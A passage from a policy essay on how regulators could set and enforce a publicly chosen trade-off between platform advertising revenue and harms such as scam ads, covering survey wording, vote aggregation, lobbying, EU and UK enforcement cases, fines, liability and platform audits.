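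Across all topics, severe consequences shifted decisions on posts by 9 points, less than the 13-point shift from changing the topic from climate to the Holocaust. In the election cases, the severe outcome was a violent demonstration in which five people died. If people respond more to what a post is about than to how much damage it does, a rate per unit of harm will be unreliable. The problem should be smaller for fraud, where the subject is always the same.

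Meta has run larger exercises. It began with a pilot on climate misinformation and then held a forum in December 2022 on bullying in virtual reality (Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024)). More than 6,300 people from 32 countries deliberated in that forum (Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*). A later forum asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about principles for chatbots (Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024)).

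Meta's guiding question in 2022 was to what extent platform owners "have a responsibility to act" against bullying and harassment. Almost anyone can agree that they have some responsibility, since the question doesn't mention what they would give up by acting. In a forum on the revenue guardrail for scam ads, people would have had to choose between revenue and harm, but Meta chose the topics and had no reason to pick that one. Meta also decides what to do with the findings. The same Stanford laboratory used the same method in these forums and in Taiwan's assembly, so the weakness is in who sets the question and who has to act on the answer.

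### Wording a question that gives a number

The authority could ask people for their rate, but few would have one ready. Conitzer and colleagues, who have studied votes on exchange rates, expect people to be uneasy about naming a single figure but more willing to give a range. *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Brill and Freeman, 2015) uses examples from the environment, such as how many bags of rubbish are as bad as a gallon of petrol. The authority could instead infer a range from people's choices between options. On the invented platform with settings A to D, someone who prefers B to both A and C has a rate between about 0.03 and 0.15, even if they could not have stated it.

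To narrow the range, the authority can vary the price. It describes one policy against scam ads to everybody but tells each person, at random, one of several costs. Suppose it gets these answers:

| Cost per thousand fraudulent views prevented | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| $2 | 88% |
| $5 | 72% |
| $10 | 55% |
| $20 | 38% |
| $50 | 20% |

The median rate is about $12 or $13, the cost that half the public would accept. On the invented platform with a billion ad views a day, any rate between $8 and $20 leads to a threshold of 0.4, so the survey does not need to be very precise. The mean is much harder to find because it depends on whether the 20% who still say yes at $50 would stop at $60 or at $6,000, and few people can answer questions about such amounts sensibly.

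Revenue is the hardest part of the question to word. Many people will see no reason to care whether Meta earns less, so they will accept any loss of revenue. Taken literally, their answers would lead to a threshold so low that it blocked most honest ads. The authority should therefore explain what the loss consists of. For scam ads, it should include the lost advertising from honest businesses and the cost of checking, but not the money from fraud. The authority could add that the platform might show more ads or charge for some features, but companies can easily exaggerate such threats. A sensible precaution is to give each of two wordings to a random half of the sample and publish both results.

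Even accurate wordings can pull in different directions. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.4 on the invented platform would:

- cut fraudulent views by half, or by 20 in every 10,000 ad views
- cost $13,000 a day, or 0.26% of revenue
- block another 1.25 million views of honest ads a day

A campaigner would tell people that the platform could halve fraud for a quarter of one per cent of its revenue. A lobbyist would mention the 1.25 million honest views but not the total of a billion. People need all these figures together, in the same order for every option.

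In Kozyreva and colleagues' survey, 47% of people put free expression first when asked to choose in the abstract between protecting it and stopping disinformation. But when shown specific cases, most people chose to remove the posts most of the time. Someone could therefore quote the survey in support of either light or strict moderation, depending on which question they picked. An authority should prefer the answers about specific cases, because those are closer to the decisions a moderation system makes.

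The name of a measure matters too. *Attitudes toward free speech, content moderation, and punishment of misinformation spreaders*, a questionnaire study about disease outbreaks, initially classed a temporary ban as a way to limit the spread of false claims, but respondents' answers about it followed their answers about punishment more closely. People who approve of suspending a scammer's account may likewise be thinking about what the scammer deserves rather than how many victims the suspension would prevent. If the authority wants a rate for harm, it should ask about views or victims without mentioning the scammer.

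The authority should also check that people are responding to the quantity of harm. It could tell half the sample that a policy prevents a million fraudulent views a day and the other half that it prevents three million. If both halves accept the same total cost, they are expressing a general dislike of fraud, and dividing the cost by the number of views would give a meaningless rate.

### Putting a money value on harm

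People find it easier to judge a rate for a harm if they know how much its victims lose. For fraud, the authority can start with financial losses. If one fraudulent view in 50,000 produces a victim, and victims lose $500 on average, then a thousand such views cause $10 in losses, which is one way to arrive at the rate used in earlier examples. The authority has no reason to count the scammer's profit as a benefit, and few citizens would agree with an economist who argued that this profit cancels the victim's loss and leaves society as a whole no worse off.

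Financial losses leave out victims' distress. Health economists often measure illness in years of good health lost and then give each year a money value. If the average victim loses 1% of such a year to that distress, and the authority values a year at $100,000 (both figures are invented), that adds $1,000 per victim, or $20 per thousand views. The total harm rises to $30 per thousand views, and the best threshold moves from 0.4 to 0.1. The health estimate therefore matters more than the financial one, although it is far less certain. For harms such as lost sleep or bullying, a health estimate may be the only one available.

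A third method is to ask people what they would pay to avoid the harm. Their answers cover fear and inconvenience as well as money, so adding them to the other two figures would count the same harm twice. Willingness to pay also rises with income. Someone with $200 in the bank cannot offer much for protection against scams, however badly a scam would hurt. Some people will refuse to name any figure because they believe, reasonably, that nobody should have to pay to be spared a crime. It is better to ask people what the platform should give up to avoid the harm.

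A government's spending on removing harmful messages gives a minimum for what it would pay to keep people from seeing them. Taiwan's digital minister put the average cost of removing a fraudulent message at about NT$111, or $3, according to Taiwan News. If the typical message would otherwise have had 10,000 views, the government was paying about 30 cents per thousand views prevented. It presumably thought this worthwhile, but it might have been willing to pay a hundred times as much.

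### From many rates to one

People will disagree, so the authority needs a rule for combining their answers. Suppose a survey finds five groups of equal size, with exchange rates of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 3. The platform has the four settings used earlier: A (revenue 100, harm 100), B (99 and 70), C (96 and 50) and D (90 and 40).

| Group's rate | Favourite | A or B? | B or C? | B or D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
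| 0.02 | A | A | B | B |
| 0.05 | B | B | B | B |
| 0.1 | B | B | B | B |
| 0.4 | C | B | C | D |
| 3 | D | B | C | D |

The median rate is 0.1, which leads to B. The mean is 0.71, which leads to D. The geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five rates) is 0.16, which leads to C. An official who picked the type of average after seeing the answers could choose the result, so the authority has to announce which average it will use before it runs the survey.

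B also wins every vote against a single alternative, by four groups to one against A and by three to two against C and D. Any two settings tie at one rate, which for B and C is 0.15. Everybody with a higher rate prefers the setting with less harm, and everybody with a lower rate prefers the one with more revenue. If the middle group's rate is above the tying rate, so are the rates of the two groups above it, and if it is below, so are those of the two groups below it. The setting the middle group prefers therefore gets at least three votes. *Widescope* (2011), a paper about a website for comparing budget proposals, makes the same argument for any proposals that lie along a line.

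Conitzer and colleagues stress another advantage of the median, which is that nobody gains by exaggerating. If the fifth group says 3,000 instead of 3, the median is still 0.1, but the mean rises to about 600. Even with honest answers, the fifth group dominates the mean. If the other four groups all said zero, the mean would still be 0.6, the point at which C and D tie.

The median is less reliable when opinion splits into two camps, because it falls in or near the gap between them and a few answers can shift it a long way. Such a split seems more likely over political content than over fraud. When Kozyreva and colleagues asked about the trade-off in the abstract, 64% of Republicans put free expression first and 66% of Democrats put stopping disinformation first.

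### The people who bear most of the harm

However, there is a serious argument for using the mean. If each group's rate truthfully reflects how much harm matters to it, moving from B to D is worth 81 points of revenue to the fifth group and 3 to the fourth, while the other three groups together lose about 22. D therefore does more good in total, even though it loses the vote. A cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses in this way, which amounts to using the mean, so an authority that chooses between a vote and a cost-benefit analysis is also choosing between B and D.

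This matters most when the fifth group consists of the victims. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) describes how, under majority rule, two voters who care deeply can lose to three who hardly care. Older people who are frequent targets of investment scams could be outvoted in this way. But a high rate may also come from people who are just angrier than everyone else, or who guess that a large number will have more influence. These groups are hard to distinguish in a survey.

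Protecting the worst-hit groups in other ways is safer than switching to the mean. The authority can cap the harm to each of these groups separately, for example by limiting fraudulent views among people over 70. It can also make the platform compensate victims, as Taiwan's Act sometimes does. The majority's rate then matters less to fraud victims, because they get their money back. But compensation doesn't work for a teenager who has been driven to harm herself, so harms of that kind need the cap.

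A citizens' panel can help if the victims take part. A targeted minority that makes up 2% of the population would have about nine members in an assembly the size of Taiwan's, so at least 35 of the 44 discussion groups would include none of them. The organisers could invite extra members of the minority to speak and answer questions, but weight everyone's responses by population share when they calculate the median.

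### When there are several harms

With several harms, the options no longer lie along a line, and the cycles that Condorcet noticed can return. Suppose the authority can tackle only one of three problems: scam ads, bullying, or notifications that keep teenagers awake. One group ranks them in that order. A second puts bullying first, then notifications, then scams, and a third puts notifications first, then scams, then bullying. Two of the three groups prefer tackling scams to bullying, two prefer bullying to notifications, and two prefer notifications to scams, so whichever problem the authority picks, a majority would rather it had picked another.

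Cycles like this may be uncommon. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014) reports voting experiments in which almost every topic had an option that could beat each of the others head to head. But rates can conflict even without a cycle. An example that shows this takes its numbers from Conitzer and colleagues and applies them to moderation, with three voters comparing a scam victim, a blocked honest ad and a dollar of revenue.

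| | Blocked ads as bad as one victim | Dollars per blocked ad | Dollars per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter's rates are consistent, since the first two numbers in each row multiply to give the third, but the medians are inconsistent because 200 times $2 is $400, not $300. An engineer could not program all three medians into a moderation system. The simplest solution is to ask for every rate in dollars and calculate the comparison between victims and blocked ads from those. This makes one victim as bad as 150 blocked ads, although the median answer was 200. In the follow-up paper *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues favour a rule that finds consistent rates as close as possible to everyone's answers on a logarithmic scale, where doubling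 a rate counts as much as halving it.

Splitting a harm into parts can also change the answer. Suppose a scam causes one unit of financial loss and one unit of distress. One voter values them at $2 and $1, another at $1 and $2, and a third at $1 each. The median for each part is $1, so the rate for a scam is $2. If the authority asks about the scam as a whole, two of the three voters value it at $3, so the median is $3. A company could therefore cut the rate by a third by persuading officials to split fraud into parts, even if voters' views stayed the same.

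### Organised lobbying

Companies have more to gain from influencing the question than from arguing over the answer. In 2025, Hong Kong's financial regulators were considering stricter measures against investment scams. According to documents that Carrier Management describes, Meta's staff helped them draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter" and worked with Google to present a "united front". Google said it had signed voluntarily. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the regulators had relaxed rules that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers, and that the final text "does not introduce new commitments".

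The regulators replied that verification is only one way to protect investors and that those involved had no power to require it. But if the lobbyist's account is accurate, the matter was decided in Meta's favor before the public could have expressed a view. Meta estimated internally that rules making it liable for its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion.

A panel or survey sample drawn by lot is harder to lobby than a small group of officials, since nobody knows in advance who will be in it. An open online vote is the easiest to manipulate, because a company or campaign group can mobilise its supporters and one person can vote under several names. Lobbyists can try to influence a panel through the briefing materials and the choice of experts. In Taiwan, seven scholars and experts advised on the materials. For a vote on revenue, the authority should publish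 the drafts, let companies and victims' groups comment on them, and have the panel approve the final wording.

Dividing the work among several routes would also help. The legislature could name the harm and set the lowest and highest rates that the regulator may adopt. A citizens' panel could hear from people on both sides and settle the survey's wording, and a survey of several thousand people could then supply the median. The regulator would have to adopt that figure or publish its reasons for choosing another. A lobbyist would have to win at several stages, and a change at one would be visible at the next. The process might take a year, but the regulator would only need to repeat the survey every few years.

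### Platforms that cross borders

A national vote covers only one country, but scammers can advertise in dozens. When a journalist bought test scam ads on Meta's platforms for an article in the Taipei Times (2025), he could not advertise in Taiwan or Singapore because both require advertiser verification, but he could still choose the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil. Meta's staff noted that ads blocked in one place reach more people elsewhere.

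This distorts the exchange rate. Suppose a national rule prevents a thousand fraudulent views and costs the platform $8 in revenue. If 600 of those views move abroad and earn back $5, the country seems to have prevented a thousand views at a net cost of $3. Worldwide, the rule has prevented only 400, at $7.50 per thousand. Voters who see only the national figures will think protection is cheaper than it is, and foreigners who had no vote will bear part of the harm. The authority should include the displaced views in its estimates. It could also require a platform to reject an advertiser everywhere if it rejects them as fraudulent in one country, though a foreign government may object.

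Countries could agree on a common rate, but they may have good reasons to differ. Conitzer and colleagues accept that two countries might use the same method and reach different conclusions. Basing national rates on willingness to pay would be dangerous, because people in poorer countries can afford to offer less. Their rates would be lower, and the platform would have official permission to show them more fraud. Measuring losses as a share of income would avoid this, because a scam that took a month's wages would count equally in Brazil and Germany.

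Meta's forum in 32 countries suggests that consulting people across borders is practical. For a joint survey on the exchange rate, governments would have to agree on the question, pay for the survey themselves and decide in advance what each would do with the answer. A small group of countries could start, since each new country that joins leaves a platform fewer places to send its blocked ads.

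## Holding the platform to the decision

Suppose the public has decided that a platform should give up $10 of revenue to prevent a thousand fraudulent ad views. The platform earns more if it ignores this figure, so an authority has to be able to detect when it does and make doing so expensive. The main European and British laws rely on a general duty to reduce risk, backed by fines. An authority could also charge the platform for harm, make it compensate victims, or require it to hire a licensed private regulator.

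### Duties without a rate

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" their services create, including the spread of illegal content. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. The European Commission can fine a platform that breaches these duties up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

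Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 has a similar structure. Services must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Once Ofcom's code of practice on fraudulent ads takes effect, the largest services must also keep such ads away from users. The Act lists the severity of the possible harm as one factor in deciding what is proportionate, but doesn't specify its weight. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

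The word "proportionate" implies that some revenue losses are too large for the harm they prevent, but neither Act sets a limit. On the invented platform with settings A to D, moving from B to C costs 0.15 of revenue per unit of harm avoided. If the company called B proportionate and a regulator insisted on C, neither Act would settle the dispute.

In practice, the company sets the trade-off first, when it writes its risk assessment. In the EU, the company selects and pays an auditor to review its compliance every year. The Commission may disagree with the company some years later, and the EU's courts may then disagree with the Commission. In Britain, Ofcom has more influence from the start, because a company that follows Ofcom's codes counts as complying. In both systems, company staff or officials set the trade-off, and they may never write it down.

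A publicly chosen rate could fit into both the EU and UK systems without a new law. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission publish guidelines on particular risks after a public consultation. These could recommend every measure against scam ads that costs less than $10 per thousand fraudulent views prevented. The guidelines would not bind platforms, but a platform that ignored them would have to defend its own figure. In the UK, Ofcom could include the rate in its code on fraudulent ads, which Parliament can reject.

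### The cases so far

By July 2026 the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches, none of which concerned the amount of harmful content on X. According to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), X sold "verified" checkmarks without properly checking who was buying them, kept an inadequate archive of its ads, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

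The other two fines did concern harm, but on marketplaces. The EU fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 because the company's assessment of the risk from illegal products was too vague and too optimistic, according to The Brussels Times' *EU hits Temu with largest-ever fine under Digital Services Act*. In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess or reduce that risk (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). This was the largest DSA fine up to that point (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and plans to appeal, according to Oelofse's *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (2026).

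The AliExpress case shows that a regulator can identify moderation failures without a stated exchange rate between revenue and harm. The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* reports that the company judged its moderation by a single indicator, which did not properly measure whether illegal products appeared or came back. The Commission's own tests found many still circulating. Traders could get past compliance checks by listing goods in the wrong category, and some shops stayed open after AliExpress had penalised them. These would count as failures under almost any exchange rate. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said that "scale is not an excuse", which is fair but does not settle how much AliExpress should have spent.

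The Meta case bears more directly on the trade-off between revenue and harm. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had breached the DSA over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, having found millions of deceptive ads with billions of views in the EU (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, the Commission pointed to evidence that the risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk reports, and said that Meta had not adapted its systems to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk. A senior official quoted by CNA called Meta's existing measures "easily circumventable".

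Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. It told The Associated Press that it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams, and that it verifies advertisers and works with the police. It can now read the Commission's file and reply before any final decision. A few days earlier, Meta had settled another part of the same investigation without a fine by agreeing to make illegal content easier to report.

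Easier reporting will help only if Meta acts on the reports, and outside tests suggest it often has not. Poland's national cybersecurity team reported 122 fraudulent ads to Meta between January and November 2024, and Meta removed ten of them, according to *Poland Wants Brussels to Fine Meta €250m*, a blog post by the deepfake detection company DuckDuckGoose. European consumer groups later reported nearly 900 suspected financial scam ads to Meta, TikTok and Google, and the platforms removed 27%, according to BrokersView's *EU Consumer Groups Accuse Meta, TikTok and Google Over Financial Scam Advertisements*. Some of the reported ads may have been legal, but probably not three quarters of them.

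Reports from an official "trusted flagger", whose notices platforms must handle first, seem to work better. In 2025 the Lithuanian group Debunk.org got 26,255 Facebook pages taken down, which it estimates had run 5.9 million ads (SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026)). Without knowing how many pages the group reported, we can't compare its success rate with that of the consumer groups. But the takedowns show that a small outside organisation could find thousands of scam pages that Meta had left up.

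The Commission has also made preliminary findings against Meta on other matters. In April 2026 it said that Facebook and Instagram were doing very little to keep out children under 13 (European Commission (2026)). In July it criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised feeds (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)). The July finding could cost Meta more than anything to do with scams, because those features account for much of the time people spend on its apps.

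Other companies have learned little from all this enforcement about the standard they must meet. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026), who works for the campaign group EU DisinfoLab, complains that by March the Commission had still not published its decision on X. A committee of the US House of Representatives had released it instead. The Commission argued that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. But when a regulator accepts one setting and rejects another, its decision implies a range for its exchange rate between advertising revenue and harm, and only people who can read the decision can work out that range.

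### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected fine is larger than what it gains by not complying:

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of a fine, *F* its size and *G* the gain.

Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, so the 6% limit allows a fine of about $12 billion. The 2024 staff estimates described earlier put Meta's gain at $7 billion a year from higher-risk scam ads and $16 billion a year from all scams and banned goods. I assume that 15% of each comes from the EU. AliExpress was fined 13 months after the preliminary findings in its case, and the same interval would put a decision on Meta in January 2028. By then Meta would have had the gain for three and three-quarter years, counting from April 2024, when the Commission opened its case.

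| What Meta gains by not complying | Gain over 3.75 years | Chance of a $12 billion fine needed to deter | Chance of a $629 million fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All EU revenue from scams and banned goods | $9.0 billion | 75% | Even certainty is not enough |
| All EU revenue from higher-risk scam ads | $3.9 billion | 33% | Even certainty is not enough |
| A quarter of that | $1.0 billion | 8% | Even certainty is not enough |

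The last row is the most realistic. It assumes that compliance would remove half of the higher-risk scams and that replacement ads would bring back half of the lost revenue. The $629 million is AliExpress's fine in dollars, the largest under the DSA before the Meta findings. So the legal maximum is large enough to deter Meta, but a fine the size of AliExpress's is not, even if it were certain.

Governments that want tougher enforcement have asked for fines far below the maximum. In August 2026 Poland's digital affairs minister urged the Commission to fine Meta €250 million over scam ads (OECD's *Poland Seeks €250 Million EU Fine Against Meta Over AI-Moderated Scam Ads* (2026)). On the assumptions above, Meta earns that much from higher-risk scams in the EU in about three months. Meta's staff had expected total penalties of up to $1 billion, and nothing so far suggests that penalties will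 exceed that.

In economic terms, if the chance of a fine is one in four, the fine should be at least four times what the company gains from the breach. That is difficult under European law, which requires a fine to be proportionate to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Politics may also make a fine less likely. CNA reports that Donald Trump threatened retaliatory tariffs after the EU fined Google €890 million in July 2026. If officials worry about a trade war, a company can reasonably expect them to hesitate before fining it.

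Daily penalties look more promising. Once the Commission has ordered a company to change something, it can charge the company up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. For Meta, the maximum is about $27 million a day, against an assumed gain of $2.9 million a day from higher-risk scam ads in the EU, so the Commission could charge far less than the maximum and still exceed the gain. But the penalties start only after a final decision, so the authority should try to shorten the years before it.

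### Why a company does the minimum

A large fine can make a company obey a rule, but it won't make the company do more than the rule requires. Khan and Wright (2022), in *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort*, derive this from a principal–agent model, in which a regulator (the principal) wants a platform (the agent) to make an effort that the regulator cannot fully observe.

The platform chooses a level of effort *e*, which costs it *c*(*e*) in staff, software and lost advertising. More effort lowers *h*(*e*), the probability of a harmful event, but each further increase costs more and lowers the probability less. If the event does damage *D*, the best level of effort for society minimizes *h*(*e*)*D* + *c*(*e*). The numbers below are invented, with *D* equal to 100.

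| Effort | Probability of harm | Expected damage | Cost to platform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 30% | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 10 | **30** |
| 3 | 15% | 15 | 20 | 35 |

Under strict liability, the platform pays 100 whenever harm occurs, however careful it was. Its expected costs are the same as society's, so it chooses an effort of 2. Khan and Wright doubt that this would work for disinformation, because nobody can prove that a platform caused a riot.

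The alternative is a negligence rule, under which the regulator sets a required effort and fines the platform if an audit finds less. Suppose the required effort is 1, the regulator audits half the time, and the fine is 20. Making no effort costs the platform an expected 10, an effort of 1 costs 4, and an effort of 2 costs 10, so the platform chooses 1. If the fine rises to 2,000, it still chooses 1, because a platform that meets the requirement never pays the fine.

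The required effort also achieves less over time. If a rule requires a platform to block ads that promise "guaranteed returns", scammers will stop using the phrase. The platform can then pass its audits while catching fewer and fewer scams. Although it has the data to keep up with the scammers, it has no reason to use that data.

Khan and Wright find that fear of a stricter rule later makes a platform do more than the current rule requires. In their model, the required effort falls gradually while nothing goes wrong and jumps after a harmful event. To make a jump less likely, the platform keeps its effort steady at a level that may be above the current requirement. But its effort reaches the best level only if the requirement jumps above that level. If the requirement never rose above 2, a platform already at an effort level of 2 would lose nothing when it rose, so it would have no reason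 to stay there.

They do not recommend excessive moderation, and it would be dangerous if applied to lawful speech, because governments are quick to demand removals after a riot. A mild version seems acceptable for scam ads. For example, a platform that exceeds a cap of 20 fraudulent views per 10,000 could face a cap of 15 the next year. The authority would need to keep its limit on wrongful blocking in place, or honest advertisers would have more ads blocked because of the platform's failure.

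Their last result matters most for choosing an instrument. Even a regulator that has the platform's own model and knows both the probability of harm and the damage can't set the right required effort without knowing the platform's costs. If the costs in the table doubled, the totals would be 50, 38, 40 and 55, and the best level of effort would fall from 2 to 1. Under strict liability, the regulator doesn't need to know the costs, because a platform that pays 100 for each harmful event chooses 2 when its costs are low and 1 when they are high.

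The model is simple. It covers a single kind of harmful event and uses no evidence from real platforms. But it suggests treating fraud differently from disinformation. Inspectors can sample fraudulent views and banks can often trace losses to an ad, so the authority could charge the company for the harm fraud causes, and would then need to know less about the company.

### Taxes on advertising and liability for losses

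Several governments already tax online advertising. Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue of large social networks, search engines and marketplaces in 2020. Maryland followed in 2021 with a tax of up to 10% on digital advertising, which companies have fought in court ever since. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the state could not ban companies from listing the tax separately on customers' bills.

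Such taxes raise money but do not change the balance between revenue and harm. With a 10% tax, the invented platform keeps 90 at setting A, 89.1 at B, 86.4 at C and 81 at D, so it still prefers A. Madio and Quinn's model, described earlier, suggests that the effect may even be slightly harmful. Khan and Wright see a similar fault in a tax based on the moderation costs that a platform reports, since it would fall on engagement in general and not on harm. The platform could also misreport its costs to pay less. An advertising tax could still usefully pay for the authority's inspectors.

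Liability for victims' losses comes much closer to a harm price. In the invented example used earlier, a thousand views of fraudulent ads cause $10 in losses. If the platform had to repay all of that, it would lower its threshold from 0.95 to 0.4. But many victims never claim, and some who do cannot prove where they saw the ad. If 30% of victims succeed, the platform pays $3 per thousand views and leaves the threshold at 0.95, because even the first step down costs it $5 per thousand. To restore the full incentive, a court would have to award successful victims about three and a third times their losses. The authority could instead collect the missing $7 as a charge on sampled views.

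Existing laws stop well short of making platforms fully liable. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer scams up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, and a platform that showed an ad for the scam pays nothing. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments provisionally agreed on rules that would let banks recover refunds from a platform, but only if it knew about the fraudulent content and left it up.

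That condition weakens the incentive considerably. If 80% of the views of a typical scam ad come before anyone reports it, the platform is liable for only $2 of every $10 lost. It also gains a reason to make reporting difficult. Taiwan's joint liability has the same weakness, because it applies only if the platform ignores an official notice. Both rules would have helped with the ads that Poland's cybersecurity team reported, but neither would make a platform look for scams that nobody has noticed yet.

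In the United States, Section 230 blocks most claims of this kind. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court let users sue over scam ads because Meta had promised in its terms of service to act against such ads, but rejected their negligence claim. A platform could therefore reduce its liability by promising less. Congress would have to amend Section 230 before liability could work as a harm price there.

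Companies take liability seriously when it is broad. Meta internally estimated that liability in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, many times what it expected to pay in fines. But broad liability might also make platforms block many honest advertisers who are new or small, since nobody compensates them for being blocked. An authority that introduces broad liability should also let wrongly blocked advertisers claim compensation.

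### Licensed private regulators

Officials may lack the engineers to supervise a moderation system. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private companies to do it. The government would set the required outcome, and one of their examples is the frequency of illegal content online. Every platform would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could write rules, monitor the platform, collect fines, or build software that directly controls some of its decisions. Clark works for the AI company Anthropic, an obvious candidate for this kind of regulation.

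For scam ads, the required outcome might be no more than 20 views of scam ads per 10,000 ad views and no more than a set number of honest ads blocked. One private regulator might meet it by checking advertisers' identities, and another by using its own classifier. Regulators would compete for platforms' business on price and convenience, but not on how much harm to allow, because any regulator whose clients missed the outcome would risk losing its licence. The public would decide how much harm to accept, and competition would reduce the revenue that platforms lose in meeting that limit.

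This division of labour fits a democratic decision well, since Hadfield and Clark's main complaint about industry standards is that private bodies end up making choices about values. Its weak point is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it is supposed to control. The platform picks the regulator, pays it and can replace it, so a regulator that wants to keep its client has a strong incentive to be strict only about what the government measures. Credit rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings of the mortgage securities they sold.

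Hadfield and Clark want governments to audit the private regulators, make it easy to switch between them and perhaps limit each one's share of the market. They accept that the threat of losing a licence has to be realistic, and that a market needs enough business to support several regulators. Social media may not have enough. If five large platforms each hire a regulator, a typical regulator depends entirely on one client. Revoking that regulator's licence would also leave a platform with billions of users unsupervised until another regulator learned how the platform's systems work.

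It would be safer for the authority to assign the regulators and pay them from a levy on all platforms. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar reform of pollution audits. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and re-checked some of their work. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors hired by the factories, and the factories they inspected then polluted less. Assignment gives up some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark hope for, but that seems worthwhile with so few platforms. The same change would also improve the DSA's annual audits.

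### Checking what the platform does

Every instrument except a plain advertising tax depends on facts that the platform controls. The DSA gives outsiders some access to these facts by requiring large platforms to keep a public archive of their ads and let qualified researchers study public data.

The X case shows how a company can comply in form only. Fabbri reports that X made users wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds for each report from its ad archive, even an empty one, because its search tool ran a two-second check 100 times. By May 2024 X had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also put researchers through burdensome procedures that left them with incomplete or unreliable data (Suspilne's *TikTok та Meta можуть сплатити багатомільярдний штраф за порушення прозорості*). Researchers can also go to court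 without waiting for the Commission. Alaphilippe notes that a German court granted one group access to X's data for a study of the Hungarian elections.

An archive can also be incomplete. French researchers searched X's archive for ads that a sample of users had seen in 2023 and 2024, and found only 58% of them. The missing ads probably came from deleted or suspended accounts, where most scams would be. Even so, outsiders can find many problematic ads. A study for Austria's regulator identified more than 634,000 fraudulent or problematic ads on Facebook and Instagram in three months, according to MLex's *Scam ads on Meta platforms pose systemic risk, Austrian regulatory study says* (2026).

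An authority should therefore collect its own evidence of what people see. It can open test accounts with invented profiles, such as a retired man interested in investing, and record the ads they receive. The platform may learn to recognise these accounts and remove scam ads from their feeds, much as Meta's staff removed them from the results of searches that Japanese officials were likely to run. This is harder to do to volunteers who share the ads in their real feeds. If the test accounts receive far fewer scam ads than the volunteers, the platform may be filtering what it shows to the test accounts.

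The authority can also test the platform by submitting invented scam ads that lead to a harmless page. If it submits 500 and the platform approves 60, the true approval rate is probably between 9% and 15%. Repeating the test every few months with new designs would show whether the platform is keeping up with changes in scams. The authority will need legal protection for this, because the platform's terms of service will forbid fake advertisers.

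Outside tests show the result but not the reason, so inspectors also need to see the scores and thresholds. The DSA lets the Commission order a platform to explain its databases and algorithms and give access to them. With the right records, an inspector can check the exchange rate directly. On the invented platform, blocking an ad costs $4 of revenue per thousand views, so blocking an ad with a 70% chance of being fraudulent costs about $5.70 per thousand fraudulent views prevented. If the public's rate is $10, the platform should block that ad. The inspector can draw a random sample of the ads that ran last month, repeat this calculation for each, and count those the platform should have blocked.

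The inspector should then sort those ads by how much their advertisers spend. A platform can apply the right threshold to almost everyone and still exempt its largest customers, as Meta's tolerance of 500 strikes for some big accounts suggests. Averages would hide this, because a few accounts can bring in a lot of the money. The inspector should also ask for any internal limit on how much revenue safety teams may cost the company. A limit stricter than the public's rate is good evidence that the company is following its own rate instead.

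The platform could evade the decision without changing the threshold. It could retrain its classifier to give lower scores, so that ads that used to score 0.5 now score 0.3 and stay up. It could move harm to places that nobody samples, such as private messages or ordinary posts that promote the same fake investment. It could redesign the reporting form so that fewer people finish it, then announce that reports have fallen. An authority can catch each of these if it records how things stood beforehand. To do this, it needs to keep a fixed set of labelled old ads to run through every new version of the classifier, and to sample other content as well as ads.

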